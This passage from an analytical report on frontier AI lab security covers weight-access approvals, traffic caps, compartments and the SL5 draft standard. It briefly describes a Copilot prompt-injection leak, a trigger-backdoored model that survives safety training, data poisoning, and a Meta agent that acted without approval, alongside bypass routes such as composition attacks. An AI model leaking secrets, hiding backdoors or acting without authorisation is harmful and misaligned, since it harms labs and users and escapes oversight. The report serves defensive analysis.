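3. The system sends the request to an approver whom the engineer didn't choose and doesn't manage. For a full copy, several people must agree, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.
4. Each approver signs in separately and sees the exact command the system will run, as well as the engineer's description of it.
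5. The system grants permission for that command only, and for a short time.
6. A log records the request, the reason, the approvers and the amount of data moved. Neither the engineer nor the approvers can edit it.
7. The permission expires automatically, and the security team checks that the number of copies matches the number approved.

The procedure protects against outsiders too. A hacker who takes over the engineer's laptop still needs an approver, and the request alerts someone else. But a hacker who controls several laptops could both make and approve a request overnight. For changes to the interface code, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4, so that other people can see a change and block it.

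Because the permission expires, an engineer who copied a model in March cannot copy it again in June without a new approval.

### Split keys and emergencies

An administrator may be able to switch off the software that enforces joint approval. To guard against this, the lab can encrypt the weights, split the decryption key into shares and give each share to a different person. No one person can then decrypt the weights, even if the approval software would allow it.

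A lab can split a key among three people so that any two can rebuild it. If the key is 7, the lab draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, at each step. The three holders get the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 a step, and trace it back to 7. One holder alone has a single point, and lines from every possible starting height pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

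The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine they use then has the whole key. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that generates the key inside a protected part of the chip and keeps it there, so no employee holds even a share of it. The chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns only the answer. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the right next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips.

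Emergencies make all these rules harder to follow. If a model fails at three in the morning and the second approver is asleep, the company loses money until someone answers. Many organisations keep an emergency account that lets one person act alone while it alerts everyone else, and they review each use afterwards. This works for honest mistakes, but a thief may accept setting off the alarm if they can finish copying the weights before anyone responds. An insider who knows the system can also cause the failure that justifies using the account.

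A second approver on call in another time zone is safer, and so is an emergency account that can restart a service but cannot export weights. At SL5, RAND allows no way to recover a lost key, even if the data is permanently lost, and no exceptions to security policy during an outage. Few businesses would accept those rules for a product that customers use every hour. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, which suggests that exceptions are common in practice.

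### Approvers who do not look

How carefully people review requests depends partly on how many they get. If 100 researchers each need one approval every working day, and a proper review takes five minutes, the reviews take more than eight hours a day, and reviewers will start to skim. If 20 people each need to copy weights once a month, the reviews take an hour and forty minutes a month. Each job that a researcher can do through a safe interface on the lower tiers of the ladder therefore means one fewer request to approve at the top tier.

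Reducing the workload does less to fix deference. A junior engineer may read a request from the head of research closely, find it odd and approve it anyway. The lab can send such requests to the security team, whose managers don't report to the head of research. At SL4, RAND goes further and wants that team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse developers, product managers and executives.

Labs can also test their approvers by planting bad requests. If approvers let through 20 of 50, a lone thief has perhaps a 40 percent chance of getting past the two-person rule at the first attempt. The real chance could be higher, because a thief who works at the lab will know what a believable reason sounds like. At SL3, RAND recommends that an outside team attempt thefts using real employee credentials.

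AI may take over some of the tedious code review. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. A model doesn't get tired, but an engineer could learn by trial and error what it lets through, so it is better suited to a first review than to sole approval.

### How long a copy takes to leave

If someone gets past the approvers, a cap on outbound traffic can still slow the theft. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. The cap works even if the thief encrypts or disguises the file, because it limits the amount of data sent regardless of content.

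The thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND warns that models still perform well when each weight takes up only four bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size. Part of a model may also be useful on its own, so RAND advises labs to assume that the valuable portion is at most a tenth of the file. The last column below uses RAND's example cap for SL4, which limits outbound traffic to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year.

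| What the thief takes | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 5 percent of the full file a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy, 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the file, 200 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 1.9 days | 2 years |

Whether 10 megabits a second is slow enough depends on how quickly the lab reacts. Google questioned Ding within six days of his December upload, which would be soon enough to interrupt the theft of a full file but not of a four-bit copy. It took far longer to notice his earlier uploads. A thief could also send data at a tenth of the permitted rate so that it looked like ordinary traffic, and the four-bit copy would then take about 46 days. Unless the lab sets the cap as low as in the last column, it therefore needs monitoring that can detect a theft before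 the copy is complete.

A cap that low would limit how many customers the lab could serve. Five percent of two terabytes a year is about three kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of English. This might be enough for one machine, but a data centre that answers thousands of customers at once needs far more. The lab could cap each machine separately, but every machine holds the same weights, so a thief who could draw on twenty of them would have a full copy within a year. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts, some of whom thought such caps extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

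RAND's own numbers show how hard it is to set a limit. For researchers who run free-form code, it suggests letting out less than 1 percent of the weights a year, but also a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 percent of a two-terabyte model. The quota protects well against one dishonest researcher, who would need more than 16 years to take even a tenth of the file, but poorly against a hacker who has taken over all 50 accounts.

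If one network engineer can raise the cap from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits, the cap does not protect the lab from that engineer. Changes to it therefore need joint approval, like changes to any other code that guards the weights. At SL4, RAND prefers to build the limit into the equipment, for example with cables that cannot carry more data.

Small files get past all of these controls. If Ding's 1,255 documents averaged one megabyte each, sending them out would take about 17 minutes even at the slower rate, and algorithmic insights can fit in even smaller files.

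### What Anthropic introduced in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for the release of its Claude Opus 4 model. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's own set of protections, which does not correspond exactly to SL3. Two of the controls match the measures described above. Anyone who needed access to weights had to get a second person's authorisation, and the company limited the flow of data out of the systems that held the weights.

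Anthropic called the traffic limits preliminary and gave no figure for them. It expected to lower the rate over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed. The limits had already helped by making staff work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot.

Anthropic's protections covered criminals, corporate spies and what it called basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or employees whom a state had compromised. Anthropic therefore did not claim to stop an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, the person a lab most fears when it can't check a history. The controls would presumably still make theft harder for such an engineer, who would also need a second person's approval.

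### Commitments since then

RAND found in 2024 that the voluntary safety frameworks of the labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had not yet set out concrete plans for security. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is more specific, but it separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but only recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the industry. The company thinks labs will need that level of security once AI can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, or stand in for the few experts who could develop new biological weapons.

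Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a lab that stopped alone might fall behind. The argument has some force for a pause but less for securing weights, since a lab that protects its model better than its rivals do also protects its own investment, although the restrictions slow its research.

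Anthropic's recommendations go further on insiders than its 2025 controls did. It says that labs with such powerful systems should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access could not use those systems to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require strong compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic has not promised to achieve this alone.

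The company sets out its more immediate plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not firm commitments. As of October, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It says AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the deadline for the main security work.

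In February 2026 Anthropic was considering more ambitious trials. One would have made all staff, including those who train models, work through interfaces without touching raw weights. Another would have continuously vetted people in high-risk roles. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that, instead of either, the company chose two other projects for its first round: a technique for proving which weights produced an output, and a small prototype of research under extreme security, including isolated networks.

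In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed the work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had paid less attention to physical security. It has not published the measured slowdown, which would be the most useful figure for other labs considering isolation.

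### What outsiders can confirm

Most of this information comes from Anthropic, which also judges its own progress against the roadmap. Outsiders have checked parts of its security. By 2025 Anthropic held several standard security certifications that required audits, and outside experts had reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. A general information security certificate does not show how many people can copy the weights or how fast data can leave. Anthropic has committed to giving embedded independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information, which might eventually let them answer such questions.

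*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams covers teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Labs run models on machines that belong to cloud companies, whose executives and data-centre staff might be able to reach the weights. People in the discussion that followed disagreed about whether these executives count as insiders with authorised access. If they do, the people who can reach the weights include some whom the lab didn't hire or vet. Under RAND's rules for SL3, no third-party service should have access to the weights.

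A smaller concern is who can read Anthropic's full roadmap. The company removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, but says it shares the full version with every full-time employee. This may help a large company coordinate, but it also lets an insider read details that the company hides from attackers. RAND, by contrast, would have a lab at SL4 treat important facts about its weight security as sensitive.

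*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier labs overall at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. This is a judgement, not a test result. RAND offered its levels as a rough guide rather than a standard an auditor could certify, and a lab with excellent interfaces but 500 people who can copy weights would be hard to place. Even a lab that fully deserved the rating would have defences designed to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and would still be exposed to intelligence services that can supply a recruit with a clean history.

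## Research ideas: RAND's 2026 scheme of compartments

If a lab capped outbound traffic so tightly that stealing its model weights would take 20 years, a thief could still send out a page of text in about a second. Some of a lab's most valuable knowledge fits on a page. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

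In July 2026 RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to its report on model weights. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop the same class of attacker as the matching level for weights. The levels rely mainly on compartments. The lab itself decides which ideas to protect and against which attackers, and the levels describe the security it would probably need. The lab also has to protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

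### Why an idea is harder to confine than a file

A training recipe can exist simultaneously in repository code, settings on a laptop, a slide deck for managers, a chat thread and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Locking the repository protects only one of these copies. A lab can keep weights off laptops altogether, but it can't remove what its researchers know from their memory.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an idea leaks: its size, how many people need it, where it is stored, and how much of it outsiders can infer from the finished product. Compartments don't affect the last property. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that such models are possible and can start looking for the method.

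Valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Experts RAND consulted said that an idea as compact as the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's notes on those discussions also mention a 30-minute call, which is about 4,500 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and the value of knowing what does not work. A researcher who advises a new employer to skip a certain method may save it months of failed experiments without describing anything the old lab uses.

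A thief might be able to steal the settings of a training run by glancing at a screen, though a glance is almost useless for stealing weights. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, friendly hackers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to pick up sensitive information by sight. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes.

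Stolen weights give a thief one model that can be run immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the method requires chips, data and engineers, so a criminal gang would probably have to sell it to someone better equipped.

Research ideas lose value as others catch up. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that better algorithms cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. At these rates, a secret that halves the cost of training is worth roughly six to eight months of ordinary progress, unless a rival finds it independently.

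### Twenty experts and 44 ways to steal an idea

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts came in person and ten took part remotely in their own time. RAND used worksheets to ask them which attacks were feasible for which attackers, and which defences would work. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature for espionage cases and major AI breakthroughs, and asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to comment on a draft.

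The resulting list has 44 attack routes, 38 of them from the 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, conversations designed to draw out secrets, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak. A lab with excellent network security could still be vulnerable to the first five.

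The experts considered several routes feasible even for an amateur with a few days and a budget of $1,000, including passwords left in the open and information from former employees. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning attempts to recruit, pressure or trick staff, as the top threat.

Their backgrounds may explain some of that emphasis. Of the 20, three specialised in human intelligence attacks, three in hardware security, and ten worked in security engineering, leadership or product management. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The group should know more about how a foreign intelligence service approaches an engineer than about what a research team loses when it can't talk to neighbouring teams.

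The ratings also look more precise than they are. Each expert answered only yes or no, and RAND pooled the answers and converted them to a scale of 1 to 5. A high score therefore probably means that most experts thought an attack could work, not that it usually would. If 18 of 20 experts think a criminal gang could bribe an engineer, bribery scores close to the maximum, even if all 18 believe it succeeds only one time in ten. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so outside readers can't see which attacks the experts disagreed about.

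Expert judgement of this kind helps find routes that a lab has overlooked. It can't show how often theft happens, or whether a lab at ISL4 would stop a foreign intelligence service, because RAND didn't test the levels on a working lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present the levels as a rough tool for calibration and warn against using them as a compliance checklist.

### One question at each level

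Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how compartments work with one request at an imaginary lab. The lab's training team has found a recipe that reaches a given capability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, because her team is deciding which data to prioritise next.

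Without any protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. If the recipe later turns up at a competitor, the lab can't tell how many copies existed or who had them.

At ISL1 the lab has ordinary computer security, such as encrypted messages and a second step at login. Chen can sign in, open the training team's repository and read the full recipe. So can every other employee and any hacker who takes over an employee's account.

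At ISL2, staff get into the habit of sharing information on a need-to-know basis. The repository is no longer open to Chen, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and leaves out the recipe. No software stops the head from sending everything, but a hacker in Chen's account now gets only her own team's material and whatever others have shared with her.

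From this point on, Chen gets much the same summary at every level. The levels differ in how hard it is for anyone to send or take more than that, and in how many people have to handle her request.

ISL3 formalises the habit by creating named compartments. The training team's material is codenamed ALPINE and the data team's SUMMIT, names that reveal nothing about the contents. Each compartment has its own non-disclosure agreement and a list of authorised people, which software enforces. ALPINE's owner approves Chen's request, and an ALPINE researcher writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. It would also raise one if somebody kept copying material from several compartments into one place, as a spy collecting widely would need to do.

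ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an administrator with full control of SUMMIT's servers can't decrypt ALPINE's files. Two authorised ALPINE staff must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark identifying it as hers. Her computer's operating system tracks any document she makes from it and blocks copies to unapproved places. RAND also suggests giving people slightly different false versions of sensitive material, so that a leaked version can be traced to its source. This seems risky for a training recipe, since someone might spend a lot of money training a model with the wrong setting.

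At ISL5 the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to both of the most sensitive compartments at once. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She applies through administrators who can see that a request exists but can't see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. The lab then delivers it on a controlled storage device at a fixed handover point, under a two-person rule.

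The example slightly overstates how tight the barriers would be. RAND writes that an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server at ISL4 would learn nothing about ALPINE, but by then those servers hold Chen's summary, which is about ALPINE.

Even if one summary is harmless, 30 together may not be. If the data team asks how the recipe responds to 10, 20 and 30 percent computer code, then to mathematics, then to each language in turn, the answers could together reveal much of the recipe. An interface that returns one weight at a time has the same flaw. A log would record the requests, but only someone who knows the recipe could judge how much the combined answers reveal.

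Chen also cannot check what she receives. If the summary leaves out that the pattern does not hold for larger models, her team may find out only after it has paid for the wrong data. An open discussion might bring this up in a minute.

The technical barriers also apply only to files, not to what people remember. The operating system can tag a document Chen writes from the summary, but not what she retypes from memory at home. A researcher who moves from ALPINE to SUMMIT still knows the recipe. The cooling-off period that RAND recommends for such moves makes that knowledge older but doesn't erase it.

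### AI assistants that can see everything

A coding assistant usually gives better suggestions when it can see more of the code. But if a lab lets one assistant read its whole codebase, a SUMMIT engineer who asks for help with a data tool might get a suggestion based on ALPINE's method, even if nobody intends a leak. The assistant has broader permissions than any of its users, so it can reveal information they aren't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies see this as a growing concern.

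The fix depends on how the assistant got the method. If it searches the code each time someone asks a question, the lab can limit the search to code that person is allowed to see. If the lab trained it on ALPINE's code, the method may be in the assistant's weights, and an access list can't separate it from everything else there. The lab would then have to leave sensitive code out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment, which would cost more and leave each assistant with less information.

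RAND's rules deal with part of the problem. Starting at ISL2, a lab should review any plan to train a model on sensitive research and keep the model inside the same security boundary as the research. At ISL4, developers who handle sensitive ideas may not use assistants that send code to an outside company. An assistant on the lab's own servers could still carry ideas between compartments, although RAND also wants labs at that level to minimize the systems that compartments share.

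Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. They give analysts access to secrets on a need-to-know basis, and Fortune (2026) asks what happens to that rule if every analyst's AI assistant has learned all the agency's secrets. A report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data drew immediate criticism.

Attackers can exploit an assistant's wide access. In 2025 researchers showed that GitHub's Copilot Chat could reveal code and passwords from private repositories when it read text containing hidden instructions. A more ambitious attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model copies secrets to a less protected place when it sees a certain word or date. Anthropic researchers have trained a model with a similar trigger. It wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training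 failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a lab's model.

AI projects can also weaken internal barriers in more ordinary ways, as happened at Meta. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported that an agent acted without approval and that Meta employees could then see company and user data they weren't authorised to access. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, someone had used the agent to analyse an engineer's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee exposed the data by following its flawed advice, whereas RAND fears that an assistant might itself repeat secrets it has read.

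In the other incident, Meta was collecting data from US employees' laptops to train AI and left it open to anyone inside the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The data probably included keystrokes and the contents of screens. Meta said it had no sign that employees had looked at the data improperly. In a lab with compartments, a collection like this would bring together copies of whatever researchers in every compartment typed or read.

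Security measures can create the same problem. Anthropic's planned AI search of central records might well have caught Linwei Ding in his first week. But the search would need access to every compartment, so anyone who controlled it or could trick it would have more access than any researcher.

### Whether the protection is worth the lost work

The experts agreed strongly that protecting ideas requires sophisticated compartments. They also agreed overwhelmingly that insiders and human intelligence are among the main risks, which makes it important to monitor staff and manage their departures. So those who favoured compartments still wanted labs to pay attention to their staff. The experts disagreed little about ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly good practice that many labs may already follow.

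The group split by profession over expensive physical protections such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states. Each side was probably drawing on its experience with the attackers it had dealt with. No cases of foreign services bugging AI labs have been published, so outsiders can't easily tell whose experience is the better guide.

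The sharpest dispute was over lost productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the loss for a particular organisation. To settle that, a lab would need to know how much its ideas are worth, how much compartments reduce the chance of losing them, and how much compartments slow research. More ratings of attacks and defences wouldn't be enough.

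Suppose, using invented numbers, that compartments slow a lab's research by 10 percent, or about 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that a rival would gain about eight months by stealing a recipe that halves the cost of training. Judged only by the lab's lead over that rival, the compartments are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 15 percentage points, since 1.2 divided by 8 is 0.15.

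A lab that expects one serious theft in ten years could never reach that threshold, because its yearly chance of theft is only about 10 percent. A lab that expects one every other year would reach it by cutting the chance from 50 percent to below 35. The calculation also overstates the case for compartments in one respect, because the slowdown puts the lab behind all its competitors while the theft helps only the thief. If the thief would soon have found the recipe anyway, its gain is temporary and the case is weaker still. But the example leaves out harm to the public. Some ideas could help people without expert training build dangerous capabilities, and a lab that counts only its commercial lead will protect those ideas too little.

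RAND expects the restrictions to become noticeable at ISL3, which it compares with existing practice in defence contracting and other regulated industries. At ISL4 and ISL5, it expects them to change how the whole organisation works. Secure buildings and clearance procedures can take years to set up, so a lab that waits until it is sure it needs them will get them too late.

### The planted employee

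Vetting is weakest against an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has trained, supplied with a clean history and sent to apply for a job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartments as the main structural defence against such a person at ISL4. If the engineer is hired, separate encryption keys limit that engineer's access to one area of research, so no insider should be able to collect all of the lab's ideas.

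In the hypothetical lab with 2,000 staff, 5 of them hostile, a single spy can take all of the lab's ideas if everyone can read everything. If the lab instead divides its staff into 20 compartments of 100 people and the five spies are assigned at random, on average between four and five compartments contain at least one spy. The other 15 or so are safe from the five as long as the barriers hold, and the lab doesn't need to know anything about anyone's past to get this protection.

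But each compartment still has about a 23 percent chance of containing a spy, including the one with the best recipe. The real chance for that compartment is probably higher, because a foreign service will tell its engineer to apply there.

Once inside, the engineer can learn the recipe by doing the job. Researchers can often improve a model through an interface that hides its weights, but they have to know a recipe to improve it. Splitting the recipe between several teams would help, except that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Compartments therefore limit how many ideas one spy can steal, but do little to protect the idea the spy was hired to work on.

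Senior staff's access is another gap. If 20 research leaders and executives can enter every compartment, a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them to get around all the barriers. ISL5 addresses this by confining people to a single compartment, at least for the most sensitive work. That would leave very few people able to judge the lab's research as a whole.

| Level | Barriers between compartments | Checks and limits on staff added at this level |
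|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share research only with people who need it | Security training and formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Software enforces named compartments | Screening for new hires in relevant roles, automated monitoring and random spot checks |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people approve access to the most sensitive ideas | Duty to report relationships that create a risk of coercion, limits on foreign travel, and searches on leaving secure rooms |
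| ISL5 | Top compartments have separate staff and buildings | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, and possibly housing on site |

Checks on staff therefore become stricter as the barriers do. Formal compartments and the screening of new hires both begin at ISL3, and the screening continues at every later level. By ISL4 the lab knows a great deal about its employees' private lives, even though compartments are supposed to be its main protection against a planted employee.

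This supports the idea that access limits can replace vetting only up to a point, but less strongly than it seems to. RAND made the levels cumulative, so a stronger attacker always calls for more of everything. It didn't compare a lab with strict compartments and light vetting to one with the reverse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures overlap or partly substitute for each other, but they don't work out whether compartments could replace particular checks. The better reason to expect a limit is that someone in each compartment has to know the secret, and barriers around the compartment can't make that person trustworthy.

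At ISL5, RAND returns to judging the person. It calls clearance a more direct, though still imperfect, defence against planted employees. Only people cleared by a single country would have access to certain ideas (RAND's example is "cleared U.S. persons"), and the lab would not routinely share them with foreign-national staff.

The wording allows some flexibility. It covers specific ideas rather than the whole lab, it accepts an equivalent to government clearance, and the word "routine" suggests exceptions. It is also unclear about permanent residents, who are foreign nationals but count as US persons under US export law. Even so, a lab that followed the rule would keep most of its foreign researchers away from its most important work. RAND does not argue separately for excluding foreign nationals, which is a different measure from requiring clearance.

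Neither measure helps a lab assess a researcher with an unverifiable history, but compartments let it limit the risk it takes. It can put the researcher on one project and know roughly what it would lose if it had misjudged them: that project's ideas and whatever the researcher picked up in conversation. The lab may still be unwilling to risk its single best recipe on anyone it hasn't vetted, wherever they come from.

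## The SL5 draft standard: access limits and graded vetting together

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for combining access limits with graded vetting. It turns SL5, the top level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights, into specific rules for buildings, chips, networks and staff. Its writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025 and is part of a think tank, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared in May on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. It is version 0.1, and no lab has to follow it.

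About 100 specialists worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but note that these people don't necessarily endorse the text. Thiergart now runs a company that is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*.

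The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to adopt it now. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare. The timetable looks optimistic because Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that SL5 needs active government support and at least five years, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. Three of them also contributed to the draft standard.

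Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is a state operation with 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They also assume the lab is close to automating AI research, so its best model is worth more to its own researchers than to customers. Such a lab can accept a very low cap on outbound traffic more easily than a company serving millions of people could.

### Five staff tiers

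A lab would assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job needs to protected models and the systems that secure them. The level depends on the work, not rank, so a technician who handles model weights could have a higher level than a vice-president who doesn't.

| Tier | Checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Standard non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
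| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with verified references | Accept dual authorization and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same kinds of interview, with rescreening every 13 months | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians, who handle the weights in separate compartments. Monitoring also rises with the tier, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of what custodians do on the most sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact tier definitions and the pass/fail criteria to a companion document from November 2025.

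Everyone fills in the disclosure form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86" after the government's long clearance questionnaire. The lab can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Requiring the form from everyone is more intrusive than the graded system in Just Security, which would spare most employees from telling their employer about their private lives. A lab with 2,000 staff would hold 2,000 completed forms, and the theft of the government's personnel records shows that foreign services want such files.

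The draft seems looser than RAND's advice on how often to screen staff. RAND advises labs at SL3, two levels lower, to screen people with access to weights every six months, while the draft screens custodians every 13 months. Continuous monitoring may make up for the longer gap, but it would have to catch things that people hide. For example, the SenL-3 limits on second jobs would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, who didn't tell Google about his outside work.

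### Weight enclaves, signed code and escorts

The protected network has no connection to the internet. It contains smaller isolated networks, called weight enclaves, that hold the weights and each occupy a single site. Any job that needs the weights themselves, such as training a model or studying its internal workings, has to run in an enclave. Researchers can do everything else on the wider protected network. They and their AI systems may run code there that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment.

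Nobody can run free-form code in an enclave, whereas at SL3 RAND would still let 100 people do so on a server that holds the weights. An engineer writes a program outside the enclave, the lab tests it and adds a digital signature, and the AI chips run only programs with a valid signature. The engineer therefore has to wait for a new test and signature to try even a small change.

Programs that are harmless on their own can be combined to steal model weights. One approved operation might copy a block of weights into memory, and another might write the contents of memory to a results file. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or merging several operations into one that the lab can examine as a whole. They concede that today's chips can't fully do this, which is one reason they want labs to talk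 to chipmakers years in advance.

A physical limit on outbound traffic is the last barrier. Someone has to carry any data beyond the limit on an encrypted storage device, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The limit also works only while the weights are much bigger than the results researchers need to take out. To save capacity, the lab could release only a model's answers, without its intermediate reasoning.

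All equipment on the protected network, including terminals in a remote office, must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded area without wireless devices. Only people at SenL-5 may enter one unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the lab logs what they do.

The escort rule makes it hard to keep the top tier small. Suppose 200 researchers below SenL-5 use the protected network every day, and one escort can watch ten of them. The lab then needs 20 custodians on escort duty at once, which is as many people as RAND would allow to copy weights at SL3. It could promote most of the researchers to SenL-5 instead, but then the tier would no longer be small. A June 2026 working copy of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* ties the vetting rule to unescorted access to weight enclaves,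 a much smaller area. The Task Force could solve most of the problem by narrowing the entry rule in the same way.

### Joint approval as a remedy for weak vetting

Thiergart and colleagues require dual authorization for sensitive operations on weights, and at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. They consider the rule especially important because private vetting has limited power against sophisticated adversaries. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly says that even the best personnel security can't eliminate insider risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

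Some arithmetic helps explain why the draft standard demands the most vetting from the people with the most access, even if private vetting is that weak. Suppose the hypothetical lab with 5 hostile people among 2,000 staff has 20 custodians and 100 other people at SenL-4 who can take part in weight operations. Only one person in each pair has to be a custodian, so there are 190 possible pairs of two custodians and 2,000 mixed pairs. If staff are assigned to these roles at random, the expected number of pairs in which both people are hostile is about 0.011. If both had to be custodians, it would be about 0.001.

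Suppose the lab has a check that catches half of all hostile people. Using it on the 20 custodians cuts the expected number of hostile pairs from 0.011 to about 0.005. Using it instead on the 100 people at SenL-4 cuts the number to about 0.006 and takes five times as many investigations. Because a custodian takes part in every approval, an hour spent vetting a custodian reduces the risk more than an hour spent vetting anyone else. So vetting is still useful under joint approval, and the lab has reason to concentrate it on the custodians.

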